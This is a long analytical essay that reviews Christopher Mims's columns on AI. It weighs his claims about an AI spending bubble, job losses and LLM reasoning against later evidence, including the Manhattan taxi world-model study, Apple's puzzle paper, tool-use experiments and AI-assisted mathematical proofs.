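Mims's suggestion that AI "could become a commodity" is partly right. Leading models now have similar scores, and prices are falling. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the heaviest spenders buy from several suppliers instead of committing to one. But customers still pay extra for quality. The most capable models took 69.5% of businesses' spending on models in October 2026, slightly more than the month before.

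### The comparison with fiber optics

Mims thought AI spending was "probably getting ahead of itself," as telecom spending had in the late 1990s. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone could fill. Internet traffic grew, but the price of carrying it collapsed, and several of the builders went bankrupt.

Spending has since far exceeded any figure in the column. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) reported that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed $650 billion in 2026. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman estimate of more than $1 trillion for AI-related spending by companies worldwide.

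In Sequoia's 2023 figures, chip spending was about 17 times revenue. The $650 billion in spending is about 19 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026. The comparison is rough because the newer ratio leaves out the cloud companies' own AI revenue and includes buildings and other equipment as well as chips. Even so, revenue grew very quickly but did not outpace spending.

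Falling token prices are the closest parallel with fiber, because usage can boom without producing enough revenue to repay the builders. Chips also lose value sooner than buried cable, which would make overbuilding more costly. But the biggest AI spenders have large profits from other businesses, while many telecom companies depended on debt.

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

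The fall partly reflected politics. It shows that investors had become less confident about future profits, but not that customers had stopped using AI or that the data centers had lost money. It was also much smaller than the dot-com crash, in which the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value. On 4 December the index stood at 24,187, still about 45% above its close on the day Mims's column appeared.

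The bubble claim remains unresolved. The $50 billion spent in 2023 looks modest given how quickly revenue grew afterwards, so Mims was probably too early in saying that spending had run ahead of demand. Whether the much larger spending of 2026 will pay off depends on future revenue.

### Did AI replace workers?

When Cappelli told Mims that AI could not replace workers, the evidence supported him. In the Census survey of winter 2023–24, 94.6% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment. Two years later, 95.7% did, and the rest were split almost evenly between those reporting increases and those reporting decreases.

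McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) found that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting a reduction has since risen to 39%.

Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, matched spending and workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms and found that those adopting AI increased employment by 10%. That figure may overstate AI's effect, since a growing company has more money for new tools and more reason to hire.

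Surveys of total employment can miss losses in particular occupations. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The monthly numbers are erratic. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. A company may also blame AI because that sounds better than admitting to weak sales.

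Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Young people seem to be affected most. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study from August that found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Employers can also save on payroll by leaving jobs unfilled. PYMNTS's *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026) found that small firms using AI skipped hires more often than they laid people off. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of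 the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause.

AI is unlikely to explain all of it, given the timing. White-collar employment was already falling in spring 2023, and that September fewer than 4% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. Interest rates had risen steeply by then, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. The calculation also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

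Cappelli's claim was right about 2024 and partly right as a forecast. AI has had little measurable effect on total employment, but it does seem to be reducing hiring in some occupations. The flat statement that AI "can't actually replace" workers has held up less well than the prediction about payrolls. Among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two Census surveys. AI's gains on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are also evidence against that statement.

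Mims's own March 2024 forecast that people using AI would eliminate jobs is partly right for the same reasons. His prediction of a "new kind of industrial revolution" is unresolved, since neither productivity nor employment has yet changed on that scale.

### What Mims kept and what he changed

In September 2024, Mims emphasized AI inside familiar software in his column *What Is AI Best at Now? Improving Products You Already Own*. The website Ped30 summarized its point as AI being just a feature for Apple and Google. Mims later included the idea among the 24 laws in *How to AI*, writing that AI will be "a feature, not a product".

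That law is partly right. Much AI use does happen inside other software, but OpenAI and Anthropic have built very large businesses selling AI directly. Mims doubted in his newsletter, Mimsical, that coding tools could pay for the data centers unless every developer started spending thousands of dollars a month. Some companies now spend that much per employee, but spending is concentrated in 1% of firms, and the rest are far from that level.

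The biggest change came in *Our AI Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed* (9 January 2026). Mims wrote that there was "a huge gap" between what AI could do and what most people did with it, and that closing it would take years. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, called the unused potential a "capability overhang". For example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found that a small program repeatedly prompting it to improve its own code could produce finished software without human help.

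In May 2024 Mims treated low adoption partly as a sign that AI was not good enough and had too few uses. By January 2026 he saw it as evidence of how much growth was still to come. He kept his view that people change their habits slowly, which the surveys support. His later view of low adoption fits the evidence better, because the models improved much faster than most firms reorganized their work.

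*How to AI*, published the same month, is more cautious. Mims writes that even the most powerful chatbots are "at best assistants for humans", and that "insurmountable limitations" mean they almost always need supervision. The publisher's summary lists another law, that AI can't create finished products but is great at prototypes. This is hard to reconcile with the January column, where Claude Code users were making finished programs. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* quotes the book's passage on supervision and the column's account of unsupervised programming back to back, without comment.

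"Assistant" still describes how most people use AI. In the Census working paper, 66% of firms using AI used it only to support tasks employees already did. Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' AI use falls sharply at weekends, which suggests that people direct most of it. But "insurmountable" is a claim about what AI can ever do, which current use can't establish.

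Mims's advice to check AI's work holds up better, and he returned to reliability in an April 2026 column. He also acknowledged that some people have lost work to AI, which calling it an "assistant" can obscure. The January column describes an Australian copywriter whose business dried up after ChatGPT appeared, and who now earns more by customizing the tool to write marketing copy.

In a March 2026 interview with IT Brew, *What's the best way to adapt to AI?*, Mims doubted that companies would cancel their software subscriptions and have employees build replacements with AI. Tedeschi's data support him so far, since revenue growth at non-AI software companies sped up after a scare early in the year. Mims also predicted more programmers and IT workers "in the long run", even if AI does most of the coding. Rising unemployment among young tech workers counts against that for now, but the prediction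 is unresolved because he gave no date.

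## Can the models reason? The LeCun profile, the 2025 columns and the experiments

In three columns between October 2024 and June 2025, Mims also argued that LLMs don't reason as people do, even when they score well on tests. He drew mostly on LeCun, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Keyon Vafa of Harvard and a team of researchers at Apple.

### LeCun and the cat

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when Mims profiled him in October 2024. He told Mims that a cat has a model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and an ability to plan, and that the leading AI models had none of these. Such a world model is an internal representation of how things work, including cause and effect, that a system can use to predict and plan.

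LeCun thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, could take decades. He expected it to need a different design, not just larger LLMs. He called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." Bengio disagreed about the danger. He hoped LeCun was right, but wanted governments involved because he did not trust competing companies to protect the public.

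Mims wrote in the profile that models can seem to reason "when in fact they're merely regurgitating information they've already been trained on". This sentence, one of the profile's strongest claims, follows a paraphrase of LeCun and presumably gives his view, but Mims states it as fact without quoting him. LeCun's quoted remark is milder: "You can manipulate language and not be smart". Clark (2024), in a blog post also titled *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, concluded that people should treat a model's output as signals and not as facts, which is sensible advice for any unreliable source, whether or not it reasons.

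### The map of Manhattan

In *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All* (25 April 2025), Mims offered a theory of what models do instead of reasoning. Mitchell had argued that they may develop "bags of heuristics", huge collections of shortcuts that each work in a narrow range of cases. Mims cited studies in which models seemed to use one set of rules to multiply numbers in a certain range, such as 200 to 210, and another set for other numbers.

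His main example came from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of compass directions between 4,580 intersections. The models saw no map and no ordinary text. The column describes a single AI, but the team trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, slightly altered shortest paths and random walks. The models gave legal directions for 96% to 99% of new trips.

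A model's ability to give legal directions is weak evidence that it has a map. The paper illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a harder test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, they can take the same onward routes, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-path model 0.10. The team also drew the street map implied by each model's routes and found streets that had impossible orientations or passed over other streets.

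Next they forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows how many trips stayed valid. The last column comes from a later study of the same kinds of model and gives the share of intersections that researchers could identify from the model's internal state with at least 90% accuracy.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 50% chance per turn | Intersections identifiable inside the model |
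|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99.6% |

Mims wrote that the team had blocked 1% of the roads. In fact, each turn had a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest-path training routes averaged about 38 turns, so the chance of a similar trip having no detour was

0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

The model completed 69% of trips, which suggests that a single detour usually made a trip fail. This supports Mims's point about fragility. But the random-walk model, which produced the impossible map in the paper's main text, did as well with a 1% chance of detours as with none.

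In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined that model's internal workings and found an accurate map. To check that the model used the map, they altered its internal record of the taxi's position and watched its next turn. In 93% of 200 trials, the model made the correct turn for the new position, which it never did without the edit.

The impossible streets arose mainly because the model sometimes lost track of its position, most often on long trips when it was still far from the destination. Such cases were very rare in its training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of trips with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The shortest-path models had no such map, so the column's description still fits them.

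A small model trained only on routes can give good answers without a coherent map, and this type of network can learn one if the training data are varied enough. These results don't establish whether an LLM has learned the equivalent of a coherent map in law, medicine or arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs directly, on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored only 0.21 when it had to recognize that two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

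Mims was therefore partly right about the models of the time, because some of them lacked a coherent picture of problems they could solve. But he also wrote that models "can't compress that knowledge into a mental model like a person can", which was wrong as a general claim, since the random-walk model had done so.

### Apple's puzzles

Mims's June 2025 column, *Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon*, relied mainly on an Apple paper published that month, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for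 eight and 1,023 for ten.

Apple compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used less computation. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method did not help.

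Mims reported these results accurately. He added that "even a precocious child" could solve the puzzles with a little instruction. That is true of the small versions, but the models solved those too, with near-perfect accuracy on five disks. The eight-disk version takes 255 moves, which few children could write out without a mistake.

The paper drew quick objections. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures.

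Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short rather than failing to reason. Asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen acknowledged a weakness in the length argument: most models collapsed before nine disks, although by Lawsen's calculation they had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13.

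Small errors may explain part of the collapse. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time (0.99³¹) and the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255, 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). A graph of those results would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is equally reliable at every step. Accumulated small errors can't explain why models failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

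Apple responded in a later version of the paper, which dropped the unsolvable cases and the largest towers. It noted that the first error in an eight-disk solution typically came around move 40, long before the model reached its output limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time so that the length of the answer wouldn't be a problem, but the model still struggled with towers of about eight disks or more. It did solve River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four.

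Each side was therefore right about one puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that an interactive version of the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse either. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) prevented it with a more elaborate system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, that split the work into single moves and had several model runs vote on each one. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

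### With and without tools

Newer models do much better on some puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles and found that models released before late 2024 solved almost none. Reasoning at length before answering raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, from 0.3% to 27.3%.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three leading models failed all 200 very hard Sudokus they were given in April 2026. In October, three newer models solved 44% to 68% of a sample of 50. They solved only 12% to 26% of large mazes, and often failed because they found a path that was not the shortest or left a character out of the grid. The two rounds of testing used different conditions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

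Models working without tools still show the collapse Apple described. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step the model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of new data, and must cancel the effect of the known terms to find the next. The formulas are random, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

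With 15 known terms, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 answered 10 of 10 problems correctly and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 answered 6 of 10. With 127 terms, each got 3 of 100. When the models could write and run code, Sol got 50 of 50 and Opus got 49 of 50. Running the code was essential. Two smaller models that had just solved one step this way fell almost to chance on the next when the researchers switched execution off, even though they still had the working program.

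Apple's team had deliberately left tools out. They compared a model with a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and is testing understanding. The objection is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, since programs that solve it are common online and a model may simply recall one. It is weaker for Koplow and colleagues' task, where the model must work out which calculation the data require before it can write the code. People also use paper for calculations too long to do in their heads, and nobody takes this as proof that they can't reason.

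The June column was right that reasoning models of the time broke down on harder problems, and models still have this weakness when they work without tools. The column was wrong if read as a forecast of what AI systems could do. Mims did quote two people who foresaw the change. Ethan Mollick expected the limitations to be overcome in practice "in the near future", and Jorge Ortiz, an engineering professor at Rutgers, suggested that new training could help models make better use of conventional software.

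### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics gives the clearest test of the claim that models only repeat their training data, because a model can't have memorized a proof nobody had found. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the result.

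By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to a quote in Don't Worry About the Vase.

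The models probably recombined known methods from the vast amount of mathematics they had read, and a skeptic could object that this isn't reasoning. But mathematicians also recombine known methods, and fitting them together into a long, correct and new argument is much of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. Automatic checking helped too, but a checker can only reject bad proofs. Alpöge's guidance is a more serious qualification, because it means the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

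The claim that models were "merely regurgitating" their training data was therefore partly right about the models of October 2024 but wrong as a forecast. Those models relied heavily on familiar patterns, but even Vafa's small shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of trips not in its training data.

The proofs reveal little about how the models found them. A proof can be valid whether its author has a unified understanding of number theory or an enormous bag of heuristics, so Mitchell's theory could still be true of Claude. But if heuristics can prove the Riemann hypothesis, the theory gives no reason to predict that models will fail at hard reasoning.

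### Does AI need a different design?

LeCun's claim about design is harder to judge, because the leading systems are no longer LLMs trained only to predict text. Developers add reinforcement learning, let the models run code and search the web, and give them files for keeping notes. If these additions count as a different design, LeCun was right, and the change had begun by the month before the profile, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But he wanted a larger change, to systems that learn from video how the world behaves, as young animals learn by watching. The systems behind the 2026 proofs still have an LLM at their core.

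Mims took a similar view in a reply to a reader of the April 2025 column. He wrote that to come close to human abilities, AI would need simulation, model-building and explicit symbolic reasoning, and above all a far more efficient architecture. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* offers some support for the point about efficiency. Its network has only about 800,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 puzzles, yet it solved all but about one in 8,000 of the Sudokus that the leading LLMs failed to solve in April. But the network has to be trained separately for each kind of puzzle, so it isn't a rival route to general intelligence.

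AI systems now clearly have two of the four abilities LeCun credited to cats, reasoning and planning, so his denial of those was wrong as a forecast. He is partly right about memory, because a system can save notes between sessions but usually doesn't learn from its work in any deeper way. The Manhattan study shows that a network trained on sequences can build a world model of a simple environment. Whether LLMs understand the physical world as well as a cat does is unresolved, though their frequent errors in visual perception are some evidence for LeCun's view.

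LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models. He has continued to argue that LLMs won't lead to human-level intelligence. His claim that AGI requires a different design and his suggestion that it could take decades are both unresolved, since two years is too short a test. His dismissal of existential danger is also unresolved, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about systems more capable than today's.

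By April 2026 Mims had shifted his emphasis, writing that AI had become more reliable because companies had given models tools, trained them on data from experts and added ways of checking their work. The experiments with code support him on tools, and the mathematical proofs show how much checking can add. He still denied that AI reasons as people do. He may well be right, since people don't need millions of lines of text to learn to plan a route, but that difference is no longer a good guide to which problems AI can solve.
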